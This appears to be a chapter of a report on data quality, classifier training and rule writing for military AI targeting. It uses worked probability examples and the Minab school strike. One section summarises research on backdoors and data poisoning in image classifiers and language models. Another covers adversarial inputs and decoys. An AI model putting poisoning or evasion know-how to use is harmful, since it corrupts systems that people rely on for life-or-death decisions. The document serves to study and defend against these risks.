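Pfaff matches his three layers of stored data roughly to the levels of war: foundational data to the strategic level, contextual data to the operational and situational data to the tactical. Commanders use the contextual layer to turn strategic aims into plans, and he considers it the most important layer for judging whether a system suits the conflict. The headquarters and the speeds in this table are invented.

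| Layer | Examples in the invented headquarters | How fast they might change |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Terrain, building records, policy on protected sites | Months or years |
| Contextual | Enemy units and their habits, supply stocks, earlier hiding places | Hours to weeks |
| Situational | Drone images, intercepts, weapon status | Seconds or minutes |

These speeds describe whole layers, and a single record can change at a different speed. Most buildings keep the same use for decades, but a barracks can become a clinic in a week. Staff who assume the foundational layer doesn't change may not check it at all.

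An ontology, which is a set of concepts and categories that defines how records relate to one another, connects the layers. In the invented headquarters, the ontology might classify a launcher as a kind of vehicle, link each vehicle to a unit, and classify a clinic as a kind of medical facility and therefore a protected site. A search for protected sites then returns the clinic even though nobody typed "protected" in its record. The ontology also lets one team write "missile truck" and another "launcher" without creating two kinds of object. However, an error in a category affects every record in it. If the ontology classed field hospitals as military installations and left out their protected status, the search would miss all of them.

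Object-based production means keeping a single entry for each real object. An analyst working from separate reports has to remember that Tuesday's report and Friday's report are about the same bridge, whereas the bridge's entry would contain both. Pfaff also describes "entanglement", which means connecting data so that people can modify it as new information arrives.

These links can spread mistakes as well as facts. Suppose an analyst in the invented headquarters files an intercept from an enemy missile brigade under a truck that only happened to be nearby. The truck's entry now lists the brigade as its owner. The brigade's entry gains a vehicle in that valley, the forecast of where it will fire next shifts towards the valley, and the staff send drones there. Each of these conclusions can be traced to a record in the system, so they all look well supported. Even reliable links add up to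 a sizeable risk when a conclusion depends on several of them. If it depends on four, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

The system still needs these links, because they spread corrections as well as errors. The analyst who discovers the mistake can fix it in one place, as long as the system recorded who made the link and on what evidence, and flags everything that depended on it. Without links, somebody would have to find and correct the truck, the brigade and the forecast separately.

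### One report counted twice

Collecting everything about an object in one place makes it easy to mistake repeated reports for independent confirmation. For example, a drone crew reports a launcher, an intelligence cell includes the sighting in its summary, and an ally forwards the summary. The launcher's entry now contains three reports of the same sighting.

The resulting error is easy to calculate. Suppose that, in the example of the invented headquarters, one in five places of a certain kind holds a launcher. Before any report, the probability of a launcher at such a place is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a report arrives that is four times as likely when a launcher is present as when there is none. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by 4. They become 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5.

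An equally strong, independent report would multiply the odds by 4 again, giving 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. But if the second report is a copy of the first, the probability should stay at 0.5. The multiplier is how many times likelier the second report is with a launcher than without one, *given that the first report already exists*. Somebody would have forwarded the copy whether or not there was a launcher, so its multiplier is 1. Software that counted this copy and another one as independent evidence would reach odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94.

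Many cases fall in between. If two analysts examine the same image separately, the second can catch a careless mistake by the first, but bad light would mislead both. The second opinion might multiply the odds by 2, which would bring the probability to 0.67. Nobody will know the exact multiplier, but assuming independence puts it at the top of the range.

Staff can look for double counting by checking reports for shared details, because copies often repeat the same odd phrase or the same position down to the last digit, including its error. Over a longer period, they can also compare the system's probabilities with what they later find on the ground. If only about half of the places scored at 0.8 hold a launcher, the software may be counting many reports twice. The remedy is to group reports by original source before combining them, which is possible only if the data still records that source.

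### Expiry dates and stale records

The dwell times in US Army doctrine are a form of expiry date for moving targets. Records of buildings need expiry dates too, because errors accumulate even when change is rare. Suppose that 2% of the correct building records in the invented headquarters become wrong each year. After seven years without checks, about 13% of the records are wrong (1 − 0.98⁷). A stale record looks the same on the screen as a good one, so someone can detect it only by looking at its date or comparing it with a newer, separate source.

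The date on a record has to be when the place was last observed, because opening and saving a file doesn't update its contents. The age limit should depend on the decision. A two-year-old image may be fine for planning a drone's route but far too old for approving a strike. When a record passes its limit, the software can show a warning or withhold the recommendation until somebody has looked again. Warnings disrupt work less, but staff in a hurry can click past them.

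#### The school in Minab

The most serious recent case is the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign. Published death tolls range from more than 150 to nearly 200, including about 120 children.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The building had once been part of the Iranian base next door, which US forces were attacking. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

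*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains how the record could stay wrong for so long. According to people familiar with the investigation, an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, in a digital tool not connected to the official targeting database. The note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. A "last reviewed" date would therefore have made the record look up to date.

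That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. MIDB is also the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which creates a problem similar to double counting. If MIDB still labels a school as a naval facility, checking the target against the no-strike list is unlikely to expose the mistake, because the two lists share a source.

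*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. They said officials repeatedly ignored these alerts for "expediency", and that this directly contributed to the strike.

Most of this detail comes from unnamed people describing an unpublished inquiry. In mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, while other officials said it had been almost complete for months. President Trump has said he does not think the United States was to blame.

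A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports. The mission said the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately. It also held that failing to update the targeting intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence to recklessness. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

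The UN and newspaper accounts differ on why planners chose the building, although an outdated record and a report of a commander could both have played a part. They agree that US forces probably carried out the strike and that their intelligence on the site was out of date, and both points are well supported. It is still disputed whether the officials responsible were careless or reckless.

AI's role is much less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not report that the school was one of them. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises a later Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that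 it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The public evidence suggests that people were mistaken about who was checking the dates. It does not show that an AI system selected the school or malfunctioned. Bloomberg's sources said staff expected the software to raise warnings, while CNN's sources said officials ignored warnings. The two accounts may concern different software or different people, and only the full report is likely to resolve the difference. On either account, someone could have prevented the strike by looking at a recent picture of the building.

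There was little time for that. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the preparation. US joint doctrine provides for an optional extra round of vetting, in which officials would review new imagery and disagreements about a target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Decoder reports that Centcom reviewed its targets beforehand, but that it is unclear whether Centcom did the extra vetting.

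Keeping target records current takes a great deal of work. The Los Angeles Times describes an effort that began in 2017 to update several thousand targets in North Korea. Updating the critical information took more than a year. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. No force can keep its records on the whole world up to date, so it makes sense to recheck first whatever is on a current attack plan. Software can help by comparing target records with public maps and passing any mismatch to a person. The comparison is useful because the maps and the military database have different sources, but the maps can also be wrong or out of date.

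### Who can change a record

Access rules must distinguish between reading a record, commenting on it, changing it and deleting it. The early NGC2 prototype lacked the most basic controls, since it did not restrict access or keep a log. In Minab, the reported problem was almost the opposite, because an analyst with relevant knowledge left a comment where it could not affect the target record. Anyone who can read a record should therefore be able to dispute it, and the dispute should appear beside the record until somebody with authority resolves it.

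Some changes are more dangerous than others. In the invented headquarters, one officer might be able to add a clinic to the no-strike list immediately, while removing one would take two people. This protects civilians if an officer makes a mistake, but an enemy who broke into the system could add false clinics to shield its launchers from attack. Additions therefore need a review too, though it can come after they take effect.

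The access problem is harder for allies, because each may have useful training images that it can't share. Vasankari proposes federated learning, in which each participant trains a common model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model, not the images. But the other participants can't inspect those images, so they have to trust that the labels are right and that nobody has tampered with the collection.

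### Checking for deliberate corruption

The simplest check for tampering is a checksum, a short code that software calculates from a file and that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Staff can recalculate the code when the file arrives and compare it with the sender's. Linking records is another safeguard. Pfaff notes that computer scientists originally developed data entanglement to resist tampering, because anyone who altered one record would also have to alter those linked to it.

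Neither method helps when the data was false from the start. A sharp, correctly dated photograph of a wooden launcher will pass every test of integrity. An enemy can exploit this by corrupting the examples that developers use for training, or by putting something false in front of the sensors. (Altering an input at the moment of use to fool a trained model is a separate attack, and belongs with the testing of the learning component.)

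#### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means planting harmful examples in the training data. Some attacks make the model perform worse, which tests will usually reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated this with road signs in *BadNets* (2017). Their classifier identified ordinary signs accurately but labelled stop signs as speed limit signs when they carried a particular sticker.

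*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of malicious documents an attacker needed to poison a language model stayed nearly the same as the training set grew. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger collections safer. The study trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the research, put the number of malicious documents at about 250 when it announced the results.

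In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The resulting model was more likely to repeat medical errors, but it still did as well as an uncorrupted model on standard tests.

These experiments used text, so their numbers do not transfer directly to a classifier of drone images. A military image collection may also be small enough for people to inspect, and an attacker would first have to get pictures into it. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on large amounts of clean data to dilute poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a special task. This matters to armed forces that start from a commercial model, because even a careful check of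 their own images would not reveal a backdoor already in the model.

Mistakes that cluster around one marking, place or supplier might be a sign that a classifier has been poisoned. Developers can also train one version without a given supplier's images and see which outputs change. If they find poisoned images, they have to go back to a clean version of the model or train it again, because deleting the files does not remove their effect on the trained model. They need provenance records to know which versions used the bad images.

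#### Decoys and false signals

Decoys are a much older problem. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) could not confirm that they had destroyed any. It concluded that most, if not all, of the objects they hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that resembled launchers on the sensors. If a modern headquarters made the same mistake, its data store would undercount the enemy's remaining launchers, and its developers might train the next classifier on dozens of wrong labels.

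False signals include radio traffic from units that do not exist and fake satellite navigation signals that give a drone the wrong position. The false position may show up as a jump in the drone's track or a mismatch between its images and the map. Fake radio traffic is harder to recognise, although units that transmit for days without refuelling should make an analyst suspicious.

An enemy can also combine the two by putting a transmitter beside a decoy. The camera and the radio receiver then agree because of the same deception, but grouping reports by sensor would not reveal the problem, since the sensors really are separate. Suppose that in the invented search area 20% of suspicious places hold a launcher, 20% hold a decoy with a transmitter, and 60% hold neither. Launchers and decoys each produce an image report 80% of the time and, independently, an intercept 80% of the time. The remaining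 places produce each kind of report 20% of the time.

If both reports arrive, the probability of a launcher is 0.128 ÷ (0.128 + 0.128 + 0.024), or about 0.46. An analyst who forgot about decoys would have calculated 0.8. More reports of the same kind can't raise the probability above 0.5, because launchers and decoys are equally common and equally likely to produce them. The staff need evidence that is hard to fake with a decoy, such as deep tyre tracks or a crew coming and going over several hours.

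## Training and qualifying the learning component

Once the images have labels and provenance records, developers can train the classifier. They then have to qualify it, which means gathering enough evidence to state how often it is right at a particular task under particular conditions. A single accuracy figure leaves out both the task and the conditions.

### From a labelled image to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that turns those numbers into one raw score for each type of object. Its parameters start as random values or as values from earlier training on other pictures.

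Developers divide their labelled images into training, validation and test sets, then feed the training images through the network in small batches. After each batch, a training program compares the outputs with the labels and computes a penalty, which grows as the score for the correct label falls. The program calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the penalty, moves them all slightly, and takes the next batch. Developers check progress on the validation set, because a network that trains for too long starts to fit chance features of its training images. When they are satisfied, they freeze the parameters and run the test images through the network.

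The collections of training images can be small. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO gathered about 50 images for each of 18 kinds of military vehicle. They used 16 images of each kind for training, 4 for validation and the rest for testing. Sixteen were enough because the researchers started with a model already trained on a vast number of internet pictures.

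Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A random split between training and test images would put some of them on each side, and a model could then score well by memorising them. With drone video, it is safer to hold back whole flights for testing than single frames.

A further calculation turns the raw scores into confidence scores. Suppose the invented headquarters has a classifier with three classes, and an image gets raw scores of 2 for launcher, 1 for truck and 0 for crane. The software raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to each of these powers, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each result by their sum to get confidence scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. During training, the usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the score for the correct label,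 which is 0.41 if the object is a launcher and 2.41 if it is a crane.

The software's scores for launcher, truck and crane always add up to 1, even when the object is a combine harvester, which belongs to none of these classes. Adding an "other" class helps only with objects that resemble the training examples in that class.

### Why nobody can read the rule

Unlike the firing program, a trained network has no line of code where an engineer could check how it defines a launcher. The main models that van Woerden and colleagues compared have between 90 million and 1.88 billion parameters, and no single parameter can be interpreted on its own.

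Engineers often check rule-based systems by listing the ways each part can fail and tracing the consequences. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, another TNO study, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) explain that this method needs rethinking for image classifiers because the boundaries between one answer and another are implicit and nobody can test every possible image. Testers have to judge the classifier by its behaviour on a finite sample.

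Heat maps give a partial view inside the network by colouring the parts of an image that contributed most to an output. When van Woerden and colleagues added artificial rain over 20% of a picture, the colour began to spread from the vehicle to the background, and at 70% most of it lay outside the vehicle. This is a useful warning, but a heat map shows only which parts of the image the network used, not how the network interpreted them. People also have to look through many heat maps to find a pattern. Alblas and colleagues tried to speed this up by having other AI models group test images and describe what each group had in common. The method identified defects that the researchers had added to photographs of dogs. On military images the descriptions overlapped, and the researchers do not think the method is ready to replace human checking.

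Shaya blanked out the vehicle at the centre of every image in MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles on which modern networks score about 99%. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. A network trained and tested on images blanked this way still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. A score near 99% on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what the vehicles look like. The result doesn't prove that an ordinary network relies on the background to the same degree, because this one was trained without the vehicles visible.

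### Three measures and the base rate

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real launchers that the classifier marks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it marks. Staff usually care most about precision, the share of alarms that are right. Precision also depends on how rare launchers are, so the detection and false-alarm rates are not enough to calculate it.

Suppose the invented headquarters' drones photograph 10,000 objects, 100 of them launchers. The classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The table compares this search with a balanced test, in which half of the objects are launchers.

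| | Search area | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 100 |
| Other objects | 9,900 | 100 |
| Launchers marked | 90 | 90 |
| Other objects marked | 198 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90 of 288 (31%) | 90 of 92 (98%) |

The classifier's error rates are the same in both columns. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 98%, but an officer who expected 98% of the alarms in the search area to be launchers would be badly wrong. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A mark is 45 times as likely on a launcher as on anything else (90% ÷ 2%), so it raises the odds that an object is a launcher from 1:99 to 45:99, a probability of 31%.

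When the target is this rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would lift that share only to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would lift it to 82%. Developers can lower the false-alarm rate by requiring a higher score before the software marks anything, but then it misses more launchers.

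An alarm that is right 31% of the time may still be valuable, provided that nobody treats it as an identification. Analysts can open 288 images instead of 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 launchers.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. The classifier is right about 97.9% of the objects in the search area, but software that never marked anything would be right about 99%. Pfaff and colleagues give a similar example with 90 tanks and 10 artillery pieces. A model that labels everything a tank is 90% accurate, and so is one that correctly identifies all the artillery and 80 of the tanks. Only the second model is useful to a commander who most wants to find the artillery.

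Error rates per image can also mislead when one decision depends on many images. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe a visual inspection system that is right on 95% of image patches and needs up to 30 patches for each item. If errors on different patches are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on a 30-patch item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. A classifier that is right on 95% of patches can therefore be poor at inspecting whole items. Stadelmann and colleagues conclude that users should expect an error every time, which is too strong, because by their own figure more than a fifth of these items would have no mistake.

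Finally, the rates are estimates, and a test set large enough to estimate the overall rate can still be far too small to estimate the rate in the condition that matters. If testers show the classifier 100 launchers and it finds 90, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. If only 10 of those launchers stood in woodland and it found 5, the plausible range for woodland is about 24% to 76%.

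### What a confidence score means

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence scores agree with actual frequencies, so that outputs scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. To check this, testers sort labelled outputs into groups with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share that was right. The most widely used summary, according to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), is expected calibration error:

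ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of outputs, |Bₘ| is the number in group m, acc is the share of that group that was right, and conf is its average score. Suppose the invented classifier produces 100 outputs. One group of 60 has an average score of 0.9, but only 80% of its outputs are right. The other 40 have an average score of 0.6, and 55% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so the scores are off by eight percentage points on average. Testers can also plot the groups on a reliability diagram. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), which proposes a way to recalibrate after the inputs change, treats points closer to the diagonal as a sign of better calibration.

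The choice of groups affects the result, especially when the test set is small, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. The Brier score avoids groups by averaging the squared difference between each score and the actual outcome.

Developers can often correct overconfident scores after training. In the simplest method, temperature scaling, they divide all the raw scores by one constant, which they choose using held-out labelled images. With a constant of 2, the raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence score for launcher falls from 0.67 to 0.51. Launcher still ranks highest, so the label does not change.

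A classifier can be well calibrated and still be useless. One in a hundred objects in the search area is a launcher, so software that gave every object a 0.01 chance of being one would be perfectly calibrated but would find nothing. Calibration also fails when the proportion of launchers changes. Suppose marks scored 0.8 were right 80% of the time in the balanced test. In the search area, the same marks would be right about 4% of the time (odds of 4 × 1/99). Engineers can correct for this if they know the new proportion, but the number of enemy launchers is one of the things the headquarters is trying to find out.

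### When conditions change

Objects can change in appearance as well as in number, as they did for the classifier trained only on summer images. Pfaff and colleagues also describe a classifier that learned to recognise tanks in the desert and is then shown one partly covered in snow. If it misclassifies the tank, it may still give the wrong answer a high score.

Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate why by fitting a curve to 11 slightly inaccurate measurements of a parabola. Where the measurements are close together, the fitted curve follows the true one. Across a wide gap it drifts away, but it still gives a value at every point, and the value doesn't show that there were no measurements nearby. A classifier is a far more complicated fitted curve, and snow-covered tanks fall in one of the gaps in its training data. The calibration check compared scores with outcomes in the desert. In snow,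 different patterns of pixels produce the scores, so a score of 0.9 that was right 90% of the time might now be right 55% of the time, and nobody can know the new figure without labelled pictures of tanks in snow.

The loss of accuracy varies widely. Alblas and colleagues took 289 images of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine and used a general-purpose vision model, with no extra training on military vehicles, to sort them into broad types such as trucks and self-propelled artillery. The model was right on 81% of the images from one video, 88% from another and 45% from the third. The researchers attribute the difference to video quality. A user could not have predicted the model's accuracy on the third video from a single figure for all the Ukraine footage.

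Simulators allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can change the weather and keep the rest of the scene the same. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison, using aerial images of a simulated city. The US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported the work. In clear weather, a detector trained on clear images found 62% of the objects, and 75% of its detections were correct. On three sets of images with mixed weather, it found between 14% and 35% of the objects, and between 16% and 50% of its detections were correct. Detectors trained on rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves did better on all three sets, even though each was trained mainly on one of these conditions.

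Van Woerden and colleagues covered increasing amounts of their images with either solid blocks or scattered specks that imitated snow and rain. The specks reduced accuracy much more. With 80% of the image covered, one leading model's accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points with rain but only 22 with vertical bars. A vehicle half hidden by a wall still has half its shape intact, whereas snow breaks up the whole shape. The researchers generated the snow by computer, but real snow also changes the ground, the light and the vehicle's outline.

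The sharpest fall in accuracy comes from Shaya's second collection, ATRNet-STAR, which contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on two simple scenes was right 96.8% of the time on held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Blanking out the background in both training and testing raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%. The background had therefore caused some of the errors, but a network given only the vehicle was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

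Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training data. Shaya held the amount of training data fixed and found that accuracy was mostly above 80% at the training angles, but averaged 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest one, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

These percentages don't transfer to a launcher classifier. Telling 40 similar civilian vehicles apart is harder than picking out a large missile truck, and Shaya used limited training data and mainly one type of network. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) recommend testing under different operating conditions and telling users where the system does well and badly. They show overhead images of Houston, Russia and Germany, whose landscapes differ so much that a model trained to find flooded buildings in one might fail in the others. The 2025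 and 2026 measurements strongly support their recommendation, because the score under familiar conditions would not have predicted the size of the drop in any of them.

### Inputs altered on purpose

Snow may confuse a classifier by chance, but an enemy can look for the changes that confuse it most. Unlike someone who poisons training data, an attacker who alters inputs needs no access to the developers. Pfaff and colleagues warn that an enemy could modify a tank so that a model labels it a truck. In digital images, changes too small for a person to see can have the same effect, but the attacker has to gain access to the image after the camera takes it. Physical alterations are harder to get right because they have to work from many distances and angles.

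In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute, Jatho and Kroll (2022) say that fooling a learning component by altering its inputs resembles camouflage, which armies have used for centuries. They add that some researchers suspect vulnerability to such attacks is unavoidable in current methods. Combining cameras with other sensors complicates an attack, but it also gives the attacker more inputs to alter. Jatho and Kroll call it an open question whether the combination is safer overall.

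Ordinary tests reveal little about how well a classifier resists deliberate deception, because they average the false-alarm rate over images that nobody chose for their difficulty. Developers can have a separate team try to fool the classifier, but a classifier that resists that team's tricks may still be fooled by an enemy's.

### Remedies and their limits

Retraining on new images is the most direct remedy, but collecting and labelling them takes time, so the headquarters has to use the old version for the first weeks of winter. Generated images may shorten the wait. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study with the Army Research Laboratory, used image-generating models to adapt detectors to new regions. This improved a standard detection score by 4% to 23% over training on the original region alone.

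Retraining can also raise a model's accuracy in clear conditions while barely improving it in poor ones. When Van Woerden and colleagues trained only the final layer of one model on their military images, its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. Its robustness to snow, measured as its average accuracy over all levels of snow as a share of its accuracy on clear pictures, fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Its average accuracy in snow was therefore about 30% before the training and 32% after, so its accuracy on clear pictures had become a worse guide to how it would perform in snow.

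Updating a classifier on only some types is riskier. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 of its 40 vehicle types from a new viewing angle. At the largest gap in angle, accuracy on the 10 missing types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images from that angle. The network assigned almost 90% of vehicles of the missing types to types it had been trained on at that angle. It had apparently learned to treat the look of the new angle as a sign of those 30 types. If snow has a similar effect, a classifier retrained on winter pictures of launchers but not of cranes could start to label snowy cranes as launchers, while the developers would see good results on every type they had updated.

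An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose outputs the software averages or compares. Suppose three models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all learned the same misleading background, all three agree on a wrong answer 10% of the time. Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained 420 models for eight image tasks, none of them military, found ensembles among the most effective ways to keep scores calibrated when conditions changed. For single models, including a few unrelated pictures during calibration helped. Improving calibration under new conditions often worsened it under the old ones, so developers have to decide which matters more.

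Software can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs. For radar, Shaya suggests comparing the viewing angle of each image with the nearest angle in the training data for each candidate vehicle, and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This doesn't require a better network, because the angle is already in the record. But the rule works only for differences that somebody has recorded, and no field in the record captures every difference between a factory yard and a sandstone plain.

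Ngu and colleagues had software learn rules that flag and discard suspect detections, such as a pedestrian and a vehicle that overlap. For the clear-weather detector in the worst weather, the share of detections that were correct rose from 16% to 54%, while the share of objects found fell from 14% to 13%. The detector still missed most objects because rules that only discard detections cannot recover objects it had already missed.

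As a last resort, a classifier can decline to label an object. Pfaff and colleagues include a sample model card, a short data sheet for a classifier, on which the software gives no label when its confidence is below 45%. A cut-off like this removes low-confidence mistakes but not high-confidence ones. Analysts may also have to review the objects left unlabelled. If the invented classifier declined 3,000 of the 10,000 objects and an analyst needed one minute for each, the review would take 50 hours. Any accuracy figure for the remaining 7,000 should come with the number declined, because a supplier can improve the figure by setting the classifier to decline everything difficult.

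The card also rules out some uses, such as analysing satellite images taken more than 25 degrees from vertical. It lists the classifier as suitable for every kind of terrain and climate, but according to the card, the developers broke down its performance only by type of vehicle. A commander in a snowy forest could not learn from it how well the software works there. The card for the launcher classifier should also break down detection and false-alarm rates by conditions, and give the number of test images behind each figure.

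### Machine errors and human errors

Stadelmann and colleagues argue that better performance figures would not solve the problem, because the errors of statistical systems differ in kind from human ones. Training fits a model to whatever was most likely in its data but does not teach it what causes what, so an output can be highly plausible given the data and plainly wrong to anyone who understands the situation. In one of their examples, a language model was told that a surgeon was a boy's father and asked how the two were related. It answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, because the question resembled a well-known riddle with that answer. In their military example, a site closely matches past cases of hostile activity but has since become a civilian logistics centre. They conclude that a person who can judge the output independently must verify it.

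They also concede that AI may make fewer errors than people on average, which their critics consider reason enough to prefer it. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a similar argument in a 2021 radio interview that Jatho and Kroll quote. He said that if a gunner has to identify 90% of vehicles on flash cards to qualify, he could not imagine an algorithm failing to do better. If the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and the person in 12%, insisting on the person means ten extra mistakes in every hundred cases, and a family killed by mistake is no better off because the mistake was understandable. Pfaff and colleagues likewise suggest judging AI by whether it leads to less harm than a human-only process.

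Jatho and Kroll reply that flash cards measure different things in a person and a machine. A gunner who passes can usually cope with rain on the lens or a vehicle in an odd position, so the score is a fair guide to performance elsewhere. A classifier's score may not be, as the fall from 96.8% to 22.8% in Shaya's tests illustrates. This is a strong objection to Murray's test, but not to comparing error rates, provided both are tested in the conditions in which they will be used.

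There is little published evidence comparing the performance of people and algorithms. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly about 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms were correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Those figures are now out of date, and newer studies of performance under changed conditions mostly compare one model with another.

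Even a fair comparison of average error rates would miss whether errors are concentrated in particular cases, which Stadelmann and colleagues are right to worry about. If 20 analysts each mistake one crane in 20 for a launcher, usually about one of them will be wrong about any given crane, and the others can correct the mistake. A classifier with the same average might be wrong about every crane of one model, at every headquarters that uses the classifier. An enemy who noticed could put a crane of that model wherever it wanted a strike. The remedy is a more detailed comparison of error rates that counts errors by type and weights them by their consequences.

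Analysts and the classifier make different kinds of errors, which is also a reason to use both. Suppose analysts miss 20% of launchers and the classifier misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 2% of the launchers. If the same launchers are hard for both, both may miss as many as 10%. The classifier's strange errors therefore matter less when analysts search separately, but this benefit disappears if analysts open only the images it has marked.

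## Writing and checking the rules

Rules can catch some of the classifier's mistakes because they can use information that is not in the image, such as a radio signal from the same place. But a rule system treats every input as true, and rules that look sensible individually can cause harm when combined.

### From doctrine to if-then statements

In *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, Hagos and Rawat (2024) use the term "reasoning engine" for the program that applies the rules. This program is usually standard software, so most of the work goes into the rules. Suppose the invented headquarters begins with five rules.

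| | If | Then | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The label is "launcher", the position error is under 150 metres and the sighting is more recent than the dwell time | Treat the report as a target | Doctrine |
| 2 | The position is within 500 metres of a protected site | Do not recommend an attack | Law and rules of engagement |
| 3 | A target is raising its missile | Recommend an immediate attack | Missile experts |
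| 4 | The sighting is older than the dwell time | Send a drone to look again | Doctrine |
| 5 | A drone has photographed the position | Reset the age of the sighting to zero | Programmers |

Doctrine is the easiest source because some of it already consists of numbers, while law is harder to turn into rules. A hospital can lose its protection under the Geneva Conventions if the enemy uses it for harmful acts, though normally only after a warning. Rule 2 leaves out this exception, so the software will never recommend such an attack, and the commander and a military lawyer must consider the case themselves. The law also forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Nobody has a formula for "excessive", so the most a rule can do is check that a named person has made and recorded that judgement.

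Experts tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them. A missile specialist might say that launchers hide near roads without mentioning that launchers need firm ground. Comparing the rules' results with experts' judgments of past cases helps find such omissions. Each disagreement points to a missing condition or an expert's mistake.

### Contradictions, gaps and unintended combinations

Rules 2 and 3 contradict each other when a launcher 300 metres from a hospital raises its missile. The writers can fix this by giving rule 2 priority, but the commander rather than a programmer should make that decision, because it affects the risk to civilians and friendly troops.

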